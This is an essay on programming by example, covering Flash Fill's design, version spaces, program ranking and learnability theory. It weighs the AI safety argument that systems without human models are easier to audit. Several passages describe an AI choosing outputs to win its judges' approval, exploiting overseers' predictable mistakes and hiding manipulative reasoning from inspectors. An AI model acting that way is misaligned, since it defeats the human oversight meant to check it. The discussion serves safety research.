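# Programming by Example as a Way to Specify Tasks Without Language

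## Giving tasks by example, and why one might want to avoid language

Programming by example specifies a program by giving a few inputs and the output wanted for each. A machine searches for a program that produces those outputs, then runs it on new inputs. Most people who have encountered the technique did so in a spreadsheet. Suppose a column holds people's names, and next to "Rick Rashid" the user types "Rashid, R", hoping that the machine will fill in the other rows the same way. Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* quotes the Microsoft researcher Sumit Gulwani explaining that this pair is ambiguous because the R could come from Rick or from Rashid. Here are four programs that fit the pair, with what each would do to two other names.

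| Program | Rick Rashid | Ada Lovelace | John Maynard Keynes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: last word, comma, first letter of the first word | Rashid, R | Lovelace, A | Keynes, J |
| B: last word, comma, first letter of the last word | Rashid, R | Lovelace, L | Keynes, K |
| C: always write "Rashid, R" | Rashid, R | Rashid, R | Rashid, R |
| D: last word, comma, first letter of the word before it | Rashid, R | Lovelace, A | Keynes, M |

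The pair the user typed is an input-output specification. The synthesizer is the system that searches for a program to fit it, and the target program is the one the user has in mind (probably A). A program is consistent if it gives the right output on every example shown. All four programs are consistent with the first row. If the user adds "Lovelace, A", B and C are no longer consistent, but A and D both remain so until an example includes a middle name.

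In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) define the task as picking a program ρ from a language L such that ρ(Xᵢ) = Yᵢ for every example i, where Xᵢ is the input and Yᵢ the output. The synthesizer succeeds if ρ also gives the right outputs for inputs whose outputs it was not given. L is usually a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language designed for one kind of task. The set of all programs in L that are consistent with the examples so far is called the version space. A program can fit every example and still fail on other inputs, and some synthesizers do nothing to prevent this. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to return the first consistent program the search finds and let the user add examples if the result is wrong.

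To choose deliberately between A and D, a synthesizer needs a prior, which is a weighting of programs set before the first example. If each example serves only as a test that a program passes or fails, inconsistent programs drop to zero weight, and the remaining weights are scaled up in proportion so that they still add to one. So if A began with three times the weight of D, it still has three times the weight of D after both rows. Other systems replace the prior with a ranking, which orders consistent programs by preference without using probabilities. If a system simply returns the first consistent program it finds, the search order determines the choice.

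The technique is about fifty years old. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described a system that took a single input-output pair and inferred the LISP function it was "obviously" meant to specify. Phillip Summers of IBM followed two years later with THESYS. His *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* explains how to derive the computation behind each example, then the conditions that separate one case from another, then recurrence relations that yield a recursive program. Through the 1980s and into the 1990s, much of the work was on programming by demonstration, in which the user carries out the task and the system generalises from the recorded steps. Maulsby and Turransky's *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology* lists dozens of such systems, including Eager (1990), which took over repetitive chores in Apple's HyperCard. Sixteen people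 attended the field's first workshop, at Apple in March 1992. A demonstration carries more information than an input-output pair, and the same chronology records a 1983 proof by Dana Angluin and C. H. Smith that a learner can get some concepts from demonstrations that it cannot identify from pairs alone. Gulwani returned to pairs. After a stranger on a flight in December 2009 asked how to merge two columns, he began reading Excel help pages, and the work became Flash Fill, which Microsoft released with Excel 2013. A successor, Formula by Example, followed in 2023 and offers the user a formula that continues the pattern (Solodkin, 2023, *More on Formula by Example*).

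These people wanted to spare users the trouble of programming. None of them was trying to keep a machine ignorant of human beings. The idea that examples might also be a safer way to give instructions comes from connecting their work to a worry in AI safety.

### The case against human models

A sentence is hard to interpret without some idea of who said it. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) treats comprehension in people as a computation that uses the listener's beliefs about the speaker: age, dialect, relationship to the listener, and how accurate the speaker's messages can be expected to be. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that understanding what people say partly means understanding their intentions. A machine that takes orders in English therefore has a strong reason to represent the people who give them, though it may not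 have to understand language the way people do.

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, explains why that might be unwelcome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, announced the post in its *February 2019 Newsletter*. The post is about artificial general intelligence, which is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Most plans for making it safe have the system learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result a human model. Here the term means a representation inside the machine of what people want, believe, approve of or do, which the machine uses to decide what to output.

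Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models is that they make audits less reliable. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and its builders test it on invented city data and like the designs. If the system knows about transit but nothing about its judges, their approval is fair evidence that the designs are good. If it also has an accurate model of what the judges approve of, it may have chosen the designs to win that approval. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them, meaning that each reveals more about the other. They compare this to a student preparing from past exam papers, whose score reveals less about their grasp of the subject as it rises. They concede that removing the human model doesn't remove the problem, because builders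 who keep reworking a system until its designs look right are also selecting for whatever fools them. They expect that pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of the system rather than inside the system's own search.

They also hold that modelling people is close to manipulating them "in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes its overseers will make has most of what it needs to exploit them. This claim is loose, since a program that predicts which shoppers will return their shoes also models people but is nowhere near manipulating them. Garrabrant later focused on oversight, arguing that an inspector might be able to distinguish a machine's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but would have far more trouble distinguishing its innocent thoughts about people from its manipulative ones. That version is easier to defend because it doesn't require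 harmless models to become harmful by themselves.

A programming error could also leave a powerful system pursuing some objective without limit. In that case, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective were solving puzzles than anything tied to human preferences, because a flipped plus or minus sign could then make the system pursue exactly what people least want. OpenAI later ran into a small case of this when a code change reversed the sign of the reward for a language model it was training on human ratings. The raters had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. A model with no information about the raters' dislikes could not have failed that way. The post also raises more speculative dangers, such as the possibility that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

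Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge two difficulties. Someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and they don't see how to automate that step without modelling people. They also note that tasks contain information about people. A transit network is designed for human passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry information about their designers, especially if the designers tuned them to stand in for problems people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a proposal of this kind called "STEM AI", a system confined to science, engineering and mathematics, and considers its narrowness a major concern. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents a related plan, but it aims to build an AI without goals of its own rather than one without knowledge of people.

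In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning but rejected their conclusion. He argues that people want very specific behaviour from their machines, and that specifying it takes many bits of information, each of which halves the number of possible behaviours. A machine that has and understands all this information has a human model, if only an implicit one. A designer who withholds some of it gets a less useful system, and other people will build the more useful one. Shah therefore thinks the research Kumar and Garrabrant want would help only in unusual futures, such as one where governments coordinate tightly or one where a single developer is so far ahead that it can settle for a weaker machine. He adds that existing safety work without human models can at most establish that a system would do no harm, not how to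 make it useful.

How much examples teach a system about people depends on the size of the task. Picking one program out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about ten bits, and ten bits about the layout of a name column aren't enough to understand anybody. Specifying a transit network that a city would be glad to have takes vastly more. Shah has also argued that how much a system models people depends more on what they ask it to do than on the channel through which they train it, which is a reason not to expect much from changing the channel. In the same exchange, though, Shah granted Garrabrant's point that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, while feedback on the process by which a machine reached its results carries a lot of human information. That point favours input-output pairs, which contain only results, over demonstrations, which show the process.

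### Human information without a human model

"Knowing about people" can mean having human information or having a human model, and the rest of the discussion must distinguish the two. Human information is any trace of human purposes or habits in a system's design, data or inputs, whether or not the system represents people. A human model is one particular use of that information.

A clear example of a human model, from Kumar and Garrabrant, is a program that learns to predict with high accuracy whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system that consults this program before acting bases its decisions on a representation of human approval. The domain-specific language of a spreadsheet synthesizer, by contrast, contains human information without a human model. Li and Ellis observe that such a language hardcodes knowledge, because it directs the search toward the programs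 the engineer thinks most promising. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) advise engineers to start by studying help forums or users to learn which tasks people struggle with. The resulting language reflects many human habits, but it contains no representation of a user, and the synthesizer doesn't predict anyone's reaction.

This distinction affects the arguments against human models in different ways. Manipulation requires a model of the person being manipulated. The worries about audits and bugs rest on shared information, and a system can share information with its judges without representing them. A spreadsheet language presumably shares very little.

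### The argument for examples

Neither Kumar and Garrabrant's post nor Shah's reply discusses programming by example. To apply their concern to it is a reconstruction, though a natural one, since the post calls for ways to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones without human modelling, and a list of input-output pairs looks like such a specification. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Input-output pairs contain no natural language.
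2. Pairs, plus a preference among programs that owes nothing to people, are enough to fix the target program.
3. The pairs tell the machine nothing about the person who chose them beyond the mapping from inputs to outputs.
4. So a machine instructed this way needs no human model.

The first premise is the least disputed, provided it is only about instructions, since the cells themselves may be full of English. Li and Ellis show a task whose examples turn "NY" into "New York" and "CA" into "California". A synthesizer can't work out from the letters alone that "AK" should become "Alaska".

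The dispute over the second premise is about where the preference comes from. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports a failure on strings of random letters. The one example mapped a string beginning "worC" to "wor", which fits both "take the first three characters" and "take everything before the first capital". The system chose the first rule, but the target was the second. Because the strings were meaningless, it had little else to go on, and the paper's remedy is to ask the user. Meaningful inputs offer more help, but that help may depend on knowledge of people. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), a user named Alice edits a group photograph so that every face but her own is blurred. "Blur everyone who isn't smiling" would produce the same picture, and so would "blur everyone who isn't blonde". Most people would guess that Alice wants to keep her own face visible, because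 they know why people blur faces. The premise requires that a preference that owes nothing to people could lead to the same answer, which its critics doubt.

The third premise conflicts with Kumar and Garrabrant's own admission about leaks, and it fits poorly with how the field describes its work. Hardy's system already tried to find what was "obviously" intended by the example pair. Lecture slides in the University of Cambridge's *HCAI 2025 programming* (2025) describe the machine-learning problem as creating "a model of user intent", ideally with a prior drawn from this user and others. That phrase could loosely describe a table of popular programs, which would be only human information, or it could mean a full human model. Users also choose their examples. Someone who noticed the trouble with the two Rs would type the Lovelace row first, and a machine with this information about users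 could learn something from the choice of row as well as from its contents.

A reader could accept all three premises and still doubt the fourth claim, because it moves from how a machine is given a task to what the machine needs to carry it out. A city could specify its transit network by example, with maps of other cities as inputs and well-liked networks as outputs, and the machine might still have to work out how people travel.

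## How Flash Fill finds a program, and what its designers put in

The case for examples depends on a preference among programs that does not come from people. Flash Fill is a good place to look for one because its only instructions are input-output pairs and Gulwani published its design before Microsoft shipped it. Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) describes the prototype, an Excel 2010 add-in called QuickCode.

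### A language for cutting and joining text

A QuickCode program builds its output by joining pieces end to end. The simplest pieces are constants, which are the same on every row, and substrings copied from the input. To copy a substring, the program needs a start and an end position. It can find each one by counting characters from either end of the string or by looking for a pattern. Gulwani writes the pattern version as Pos(r₁, r₂, c), meaning the c-th place where text matching r₁ ends and text matching r₂ begins. If c is negative, the count runs from the right.

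The patterns r₁ and r₂ are short sequences of tokens. Most tokens stand for a run of characters of one kind, such as digits, letters, capitals or spaces. Each punctuation mark has its own token, as do the start and end of the string. Even with these few tokens, a program can extract a substring that no token describes by describing the text around it. For example, one user of an Excel help forum wanted the quantity from product lines such as "CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ". No token describes "3.6 OZ", but a program can start just before the first number and copy everything to the end of the line.

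The language also has loops and conditionals. A loop repeats a piece, raising a counter w by one each time, and stops when there is nothing left to copy. Looping over "copy the w-th capital" turns "International Business Machines" into "IBM". A conditional chooses between branches by testing whether the input contains at least k matches of a pattern. Excel's product team supplied a task that needs a conditional, which was to put phone numbers into a single format and add the area code 425 where it is missing, so that "510.220.5586" becomes "510-220-5586" and "235 7654" becomes "425-235-7654". A suitable program tests whether the cell contains three numbers and, if it does, joins them with hyphens. Otherwise it writes "425-" followed by the two numbers with a hyphen between them.

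Gulwani kept the patterns simple because the algorithm has to list every pattern that matches at a given place, and a richer pattern language would make that too slow. The patterns cannot express "either this or that", for example.

### Storing every program at once

Given one input-output pair, the algorithm collects every program without branches that turns the input into the output, except some with unusual loops. Even a short piece of output can be produced in many ways. Gulwani lists five ways to get "706" from "425-706-7709", out of far more than five. Here is what each would copy from three other phone numbers.

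| Program | 425-706-7709 | (425)-706-7709 | 510.220.5586 | 1-425-706-7709 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second number | 706 | 706 | 220 | 425 |
| The second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 706 | 220 | 706 |
| Everything between the first hyphen and the last | 706 | 706 | nothing | 425-706 |
| The first number with a hyphen on both sides | 706 | 706 | nothing | 425 |
| The first number that follows a number and a hyphen | 706 | 7709 | nothing | 425 |

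Suppose the user adds the number with dots as a second example and asks for "220". This rules out the three programs that rely on hyphens. "The second number" and "the second-to-last run of letters or digits" both remain, and they give the same result on any number written in three groups but different results on rows with more or fewer groups. On "235 7654", for instance, the first program copies "7654" and the second program copies "235".

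Listing programs one by one would take far too long, so the algorithm stores them in a graph. It makes a node for each position in the output, including both ends, and draws an edge from each node to every later one. Each edge holds all the expressions that could produce the text between its two nodes. Any path from the first node to the last is a complete program. The output "425-706-7709" has 12 characters, which gives 13 nodes and 78 edges. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to cut the output into pieces, and most pieces have several possible sources, so the graph represents far more programs than it has nodes and edges.

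The algorithm stores substring expressions in a similarly compact way. Any valid start position can be paired with any valid end position, so it keeps a list of each. A thousand starts and a thousand ends take two thousand entries but represent a million expressions. The algorithm also groups tokens that match in the same places. In "425-706-7709", a run of digits and a run of letters or digits match the same text, so one entry covers both until another example distinguishes them.

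Computer scientists call this way of storing and combining version spaces a version space algebra. Gulwani and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Tom Mitchell, who used it to learn Boolean functions, and say that Tessa Lau and others working on programming by demonstration extended it to more complex functions. A later version of the tool, which could also look things up in tables, used structures that averaged about 600 symbols and typically represented 10²⁰ expressions each.

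### What a second example does

When the user adds an example, the algorithm builds a graph for it and intersects that graph with the existing one. Each node in the resulting graph pairs a node from one with a node from the other, and each edge keeps only the expressions that both original edges carry. Constants remain only if they are identical. Adding "Lovelace, A" therefore eliminates the program that always writes "Rashid, R" but keeps "copy the last word".

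Sometimes two examples have no program in common, so no single branch can handle both. The algorithm then sorts the examples into groups. It starts with each example in its own group and merges groups that still share a program, favouring merges that leave other merges possible. It aims for the fewest groups, because a program with a separate branch for every example would not generalize to new rows. Next it looks for a test that separates each group from the others. It builds the test one condition at a time, scoring each candidate by the number of inputs inside the group that satisfy it, multiplied by the number outside that don't. For the phone numbers, "contains at least three numbers" separates the two groups perfectly.

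Merging can also go wrong. Suppose the user's only examples are "(425)-706-7709", which should become "425-706-7709", and "235 7654", which should become "425-235-7654". A program without branches can fit both by writing "425-", then the second-to-last number, a hyphen and the last number. The algorithm would therefore merge the two examples, and "323-708-7700" further down the column would become "425-708-7700", which has the right format but the wrong area code. QuickCode highlights cells where the surviving programs produce different outputs, but it wouldn't highlight this one, since they all write 425.

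### Ranking, and the results of 2011

Many programs usually remain after the last intersection, and a ranking decides among them. Gulwani appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right, and defines what counts as simple. Programs with fewer pieces rank higher. Copying text from the input ranks above writing a constant, on the grounds that text meant to be constant is unlikely to appear in the input as well. Finding a position by pattern ranks above counting characters. Tokens for large classes of characters rank above tokens for small ones, and the tokens for the start and end of the string rank above all others. Gulwani says that some of these choices are "subjective" and defends them by their results.

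Preferring programs with fewer pieces is ordinary Occam's razor. The rule about constants is a guess about how people use spreadsheets, and someone who mostly added fixed labels would have reason to reverse it.

QuickCode performed well for a 2011 system. Gulwani tested it on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team, with up to ten example pairs each, and it took less than 0.1 seconds on average. Every problem took at most four rounds of interaction, and usually only one if the user started with an example of each format in the column. Gulwani's colleague Rishabh Singh used it to write part of its next version. Given two examples, it turned a list of international dialling codes into more than 200 lines of code in under a minute.

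These figures measure how well the tool suits Excel users. They are weaker evidence about learning from examples in general, because many of the test problems came from the same kind of forum that Gulwani had studied to design the language. Gulwani found no task that the language could express but the algorithm failed to learn. The language could not express several tasks, most of which depended on what the text meant, such as finding the day of the week for a date.

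### What the designers knew about people

The forums supplied test problems and also guided the design of the language, which Gulwani meant to cover the tasks that people posted there. In one thread that Gulwani describes, a user wanted the phone numbers from a column of long, messy lines. The expert who answered suggested taking the 12 characters after the first "]", which failed on a line that had no bracket. The expert then suggested taking the first hyphen, the three characters before it and the eight after it, which failed on a line containing "GEDA-MARY". A third program, which looked for the pattern ???-???-????, satisfied the user. Gulwani wanted the synthesizer to take over the expert's job.

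The tokens are useful because of how people write, though they look neutral because they are defined by properties of characters, such as being a digit or a capital. For example, to get the initial of each first name from a column containing "Dr. Eran Yahav", "Prof. Kathleen S. Fisher" and "Bill Gates, Sr.", Gulwani's program takes the first letter of the first word that has no dot after it. The program doesn't refer to doctors or professors. It works because people tend to put a dot after a shortened title, so it would return P instead of K for "Professor Kathleen Fisher".

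Later versions included such knowledge directly. To turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008", Gulwani and colleagues added a table of the twelve months and another of the ordinal endings for the numbers 1 to 31. Singh and Gulwani explain how to search for programs that use such tables in *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012). They too call some of their ranking choices subjective.

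The ranking changed most. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) shows why fixed rules were not enough. A user who types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger" wants "Mr." on every row, but the tool finds more than a thousand ways to copy the "r" in "Mr." from "Roger". A rule that favours copying would fail here, though it would work for a user who types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser" and wants the "M" copied.

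They solved this by learning the ranking from training tasks, which, like the earlier test problems, came from the Excel team and help forums. They described each expression by features, such as the length of the copied text, whether constants surround it in the output, and how often that kind of expression is useful in practice. They then used an optimisation procedure called gradient descent to adjust the weight of each feature, aiming to rank at least one correct program above all the incorrect ones. On more than 175 tasks, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the hand-written ranking to 1.48 with the learned one, and a single example was enough for 74% of the tasks.

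The ranking replaces examples that users would otherwise have to type with information from earlier users' requests. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) reports that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from one example. Because the ranking depends on information from people, Flash Fill is poor evidence that a preference free of human influence would be enough. The figure of 4.17 doesn't show how such a preference would perform either, because the hand-written ranking already contained guesses about what people want.

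### Six slashes and "Do. Oliver"

Ben Zorn, another of Gulwani's colleagues, wanted to know how many visits a website's "pictures" folder had received. The spreadsheet had one column of page addresses and one of visit counts. In a third column, Zorn repeated the count wherever the address contained "pictures" and typed 0 elsewhere. QuickCode had no token for the word "pictures", so Gulwani was surprised when it filled the column correctly. Its program copied the visit count if the address had at least six slashes. The address "/um/people/sumitg/pictures/verona/index.html" has six, while "/um/people/sumitg/pubs/speed.html" has five. The rule worked because only the picture pages in Zorn's data had six.

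The slash rule worked for that spreadsheet, and Gulwani presents it as a success. But it would not have counted a page saved directly in the pictures folder, and it would have counted a page in a subfolder of "pubs" as a picture. More examples from the same spreadsheet could not have exposed the problem, because the rule was right on every row. The intended program wasn't a candidate, because the language had no way to name the folder. Gulwani mentions a hidden option for adding tokens that would have fixed this.

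*BlinkFill* (Singh, 2016) takes tokens from the user's column, so programs can use a word that repeats down the rows. On 207 tasks, BlinkFill needed an average of 1.27 examples, compared with 1.53 for Flash Fill. Part of its vocabulary comes from the user's data instead of the designers' choices, but that data is human writing too. BlinkFill has no conditionals, so it couldn't have solved Zorn's problem.

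In the other failure, the language could express the right program, but the ranking put a wrong one first. By then Microsoft had generalised the method into PROSE, a library that produces a synthesizer for any language an engineer defines. PROSE came with a ranking that its developers had written by hand. Ellis and Gulwani gave PROSE a column of professors' first names and one example, "Dr. Rebecca" for "Rebecca". It returned "Do. Oliver" for "Oliver".

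The program had written a "D", copied the first letter of the name in lowercase, and then added a dot, a space and the whole name. Two reasonable preferences led to this. PROSE favoured programs with fewer constants, since a program full of constants usually fits only the example. It also favoured copying from the start of a string, because users often want that. With "Rebecca", both preferences favoured taking the "r" of "Dr." from the name.

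Ellis and Gulwani learned a preference from data based only on the program's code, and it made the same error. They had more success when they used what a program does as it runs. The bad program copies the "R" of "Rebecca" twice, once for the title and once as part of the name, and programs that people intend seldom copy the same text twice. Penalizing repeated copying was enough to demote the bad program.

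They also added a preference for outputs that resemble one another, along with some knowledge of names, places and dates. Given "Brenda" as the output for "Brenda Everroad", PROSE had reduced "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie Phillips" to "Cheryl J. Adams and Binnie". With the additional human information, the new version returned "Cheryl".

### Errors that nobody notices

"Do. Oliver" is easy to spot in the column, but other mistakes are harder to see. *General-purpose Declarative Inductive Programming with Domain-Specific Background Knowledge for Data Wrangling Automation* (2018) reports a test in which the example gave "29th" as the day in "3/29/86". Flash Fill took the second number on the other rows too, so "27/07/2007" became "07th". A person would see that 27 can't be a month and that the column mixes two date formats. Flash Fill got every test row wrong, though each answer looked like a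 day of the month, while a rival system with built-in knowledge of dates got them all right.

John Walkenbach, who wrote popular Excel textbooks, warned about this soon after Flash Fill came out. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes him as saying that "it can also lead to lots of bad data". He expected most results to be fine, but he also expected users to miss the exceptions unless they checked very carefully.

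Flash Fill is still part of Excel in 2026. Office Watch's *Excel Flash Fill Magic* says it works on Windows and Mac in every version since 2013. It still fills cells with fixed text, which Hurst (2025), in *Formula by Example*, considers its main drawback. The newer Formula by Example feature writes a formula instead. Office Watch's *Better Than Flash Fill* suggests other replacements, such as functions like TEXTSPLIT that split text by an explicit rule.

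Another advantage of a formula is that the user can inspect it. If Zorn's column had contained one, the slash count would have been visible. That only helps people who can follow the program, though. Microsoft's PowerShell, a tool for system administrators, has a related feature that extracts data from text files by example. After expert users complained that they couldn't see what it was doing, Microsoft added an option to display the program. Mayer and colleagues report that one of the experts replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

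### Human information, but is there a human model?

The 2011 prototype contains a good deal of human information but, on any reasonable reading, no human model. Its designers did the modelling, and the finished program applies their rules about strings without representing a user. It comes closest to modelling the user when it handles typing errors. When a user typed "Kimberley, J." as the output for Kimberly Jones, the example fitted no pattern that the others shared, so QuickCode asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J.". This behaviour relies on the designers' assumption that people make slips, but the program only checks whether it can find a consistent rule by leaving an example out.

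Whether the learned ranking counts as a human model is less clear. Training adjusted its weights so that the programs people wanted would rank first, so its score roughly estimates how likely someone is to want a given program. On a literal reading of the definition, the ranking is arguably a human model, though a very limited one that covers only which string programs people ask for. It can't represent a user who is in a hurry or who would accept a wrong answer, so Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about manipulation doesn't apply. Gulwani raised the "fascinating prospect" of adjusting the ranking to each user's recent tasks. A tool that did so would hold information about a particular person, though still only about which string programs that person prefers.

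Their concern about audits is harder to dismiss. Ellis and Gulwani's system ranks programs higher when their outputs resemble one another, and a person checking a column by eye also looks for the entry that doesn't resemble the rest. This ranking therefore removes mistakes the user would have caught, such as a stray bracket, and leaves those that blend in, such as a well-formed phone number with the wrong area code. The user is still better off if the total number of mistakes falls, as it did in Ellis and Gulwani's tests. But the fact that a column looks right is now weaker evidence that it is right, even if the system has no model of the person checking it.

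## What a finite set of examples can and cannot determine

Flash Fill's ranking came from people, but that may be true only of Flash Fill. The second premise of the argument for examples requires only that some preference that doesn't come from people would also work. Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied how much a learner can infer from examples alone and how much it must have beforehand.

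Input-output pairs cannot determine a program without some preference among the programs that fit them. Suppose program A, which writes the last word, a comma and the first letter of the first word, fits every row so far. For an input the user hasn't shown, such as "Grace Hopper", and any text, such as "zebra", the program "if the input is Grace Hopper, write zebra; otherwise do what A does" also fits every row. A program like this exists for every unseen input and every possible text, so after any finite number of examples, infinitely many consistent programs remain, and for any text, at least one of them would write it in the next cell. A language can exclude such programs only if it cannot express them. Flash Fill's language excludes this one because its tests count patterns and can't check for a particular name.

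### Learning with no limit on examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who wanted a precise model of language learning, asked what a learner could achieve if the examples never ran out. In the version for functions, the learner receives the pairs (0, f(0)), (1, f(1)), (2, f(2)) and so on for some unknown function f. After each pair it outputs a program. It identifies f in the limit if it changes its program only finitely many times and the final program computes f. It identifies a class of functions if it does this for every function in the class. The definition also covers functions on text, since any text can be encoded as a number.

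A simple learner succeeds for many classes. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, explain Gold's method, identification by enumeration. It needs a list of programs that a computer can generate, that covers the whole class, and in which every program halts on every input. After each pair, the learner outputs the first program in the list that fits all the pairs so far. Any wrong program ahead of the target gives a wrong value on some input, so the learner rules it out once the pair for that input appears. Only finitely many programs come before the target, and the target fits every pair, so the learner eventually reaches the target and keeps it.

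The primitive recursive functions have such a list. These are, roughly, the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. They include ordinary arithmetic, sorting and practically everything people do to a column of text. The order of the list is a preference among programs, and any order works. So for this class, the second premise is true if the user is willing to keep giving examples forever.

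The order does affect the number of errors. If the target is the millionth function in the list, enumeration may make a million wrong predictions before reaching it. For functions with yes-or-no values, Barzdin and Freivalds found that predicting whatever the majority of the remaining candidates predict leads to far fewer errors, because each error eliminates at least half of those candidates. The method makes at most 4 log₂ n errors when it is applied to blocks of increasing size and the target is n-th in the list, or about 80 for the millionth function.

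Enumeration fails for the class of all total computable functions, which are the functions that some program can compute on every input. No computer can list programs for all of them without including some that run forever on some inputs. If one could, the function whose value at x is one more than the x-th program's output on x would also be total and computable, but it would differ from every program in the list.

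Gold proved that no other computable learner can identify this class either. Suppose some learner S could. We start with a short run of values, such as a single 0, and note which program S outputs. We then try extending the run with more and more 0s and, separately, with more and more 1s. Continuing either extension forever gives a computable function, so S must eventually settle on a correct program for each. The two functions differ, so S must change its program on at least one of them, and a search will find a point where it does. We add the 0s or 1s that caused the change to the run, then repeat the process with the new program. Repeating this forever gives a value for every input, and the resulting function is computable because the procedure computes it. But S changes its program infinitely often on that function, so S never identifies it.

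This result has little bearing on spreadsheets, where programs always halt. The learner's difficulty is that it can't distinguish a slow program from one that will never halt. Information about running time removes this difficulty, without any information about people. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves that a learner can identify all the functions computable in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It also proves that a learner can identify every computable function if each input-output pair comes with a rough upper limit on the number of steps the computation took.

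A bigger limitation for users is that Gold's definition doesn't require the learner to detect when it has reached its final answer. Zeugmann and Zilles also describe learners that must signal that their answer is final. Such a learner can't handle a class containing a function whose every finite set of examples also fits another function in the class. This rules out even the class of functions that are zero from some point on, because however many zeros the learner has seen, the next value could be nonzero. A synthesizer that tells the user "no more examples needed" is therefore relying on something other than the examples.

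### When there are only positive examples

Gold also considered a learner that is shown only members of a set and is never told what is not a member. He was thinking of children, who hear plenty of correct sentences but are seldom told which sentences are wrong. He showed that no learner can identify, from such examples, a class of languages (sets of strings) that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. This rules out the class of all languages that regular expressions describe. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed.

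*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) gives a short proof. If a learner identifies the infinite language, some finite sequence of its strings must lock in the learner's answer, so that no further string from the language changes it. Otherwise one could keep inserting strings that change the answer, and the learner would never settle. But the strings in the locking sequence also form a finite language in the class. If that language is the target, the learner sees the same few strings repeated forever and keeps answering with the infinite language.

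Dana Angluin worked out exactly when learning from positive examples succeeds. Every language L in the class must have a finite set of members, called its telltale, such that no other language in the class both contains the telltale and lies entirely inside L. A computer must also be able to list the members of each telltale. For example, the class of sets that each contain every positive whole number except one is learnable, because a learner can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. Adding the set of all positive whole numbers makes the class unlearnable, because any finite collection of numbers also fits inside a set that lacks some other number.

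Input-output pairs mostly avoid the problem of overly general programs, because each pair excludes every other output for its input. For example, giving "Rashid, R" as the output for "Rick Rashid" rules out any program that returns something else for that name. But when a user highlights a few phone numbers in a text file to show a tool what to extract, "select everything" fits any set of highlights. Ruling it out requires either a negative example or a preference for smaller selections.

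### How many examples are enough

Gold's theorems put no limit on the number of examples, but spreadsheet users want to type only one or two. Shafer recounts that in the 1980s Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" model replaced Gold's definition of learning. Valiant's model allows some error and accounts for the number of examples needed.

Suppose the target belongs to a finite class H, and the examples are random draws from the same source as the inputs the program will later meet. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such programs, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

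m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If programs are 20 bits long, there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million, and ln|H| is 13.86. If we allow a 5% error rate (ε = 0.05) and a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Adding the two logarithms and dividing by ε gives 16.86/0.05, or 338 examples, rounded up. Flash Fill needed about one and a half examples on average, although its language contains far more than a million programs.

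Part of the gap exists because the formula gives a number that is always enough, while one row of names can eliminate nearly every program in a language. But some differences do take many random examples to find. Program D, which takes its initial from the word before the last, agrees with A except on names of three or more words. If 5% of the names in a column are that long, three random rows will include one only 14% of the time. It takes 59 random rows to have a 95% chance of seeing one, even if A and D are the only candidates left.

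The user could give fewer examples if the language omitted D, which narrows the class, or if a prior favoured A. The user could also type the row for John Maynard Keynes first, and that one example would be enough. If the learner always picks the consistent program with the most prior weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln|H| in the formula, where w is the weight of the target. A prior that gave a 20-bit target a weight of one eighth would reduce the number of examples needed from 338 to 102.

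The second premise allows a narrow language and a prior, provided neither comes from people. Relying on well-chosen rows raises the doubt about the third premise again, because the choice of rows carries information about the user. Theorists of teaching have calculated the minimum number of examples a helpful teacher needs, and others have studied machines that choose the inputs themselves.

### Solomonoff's prior

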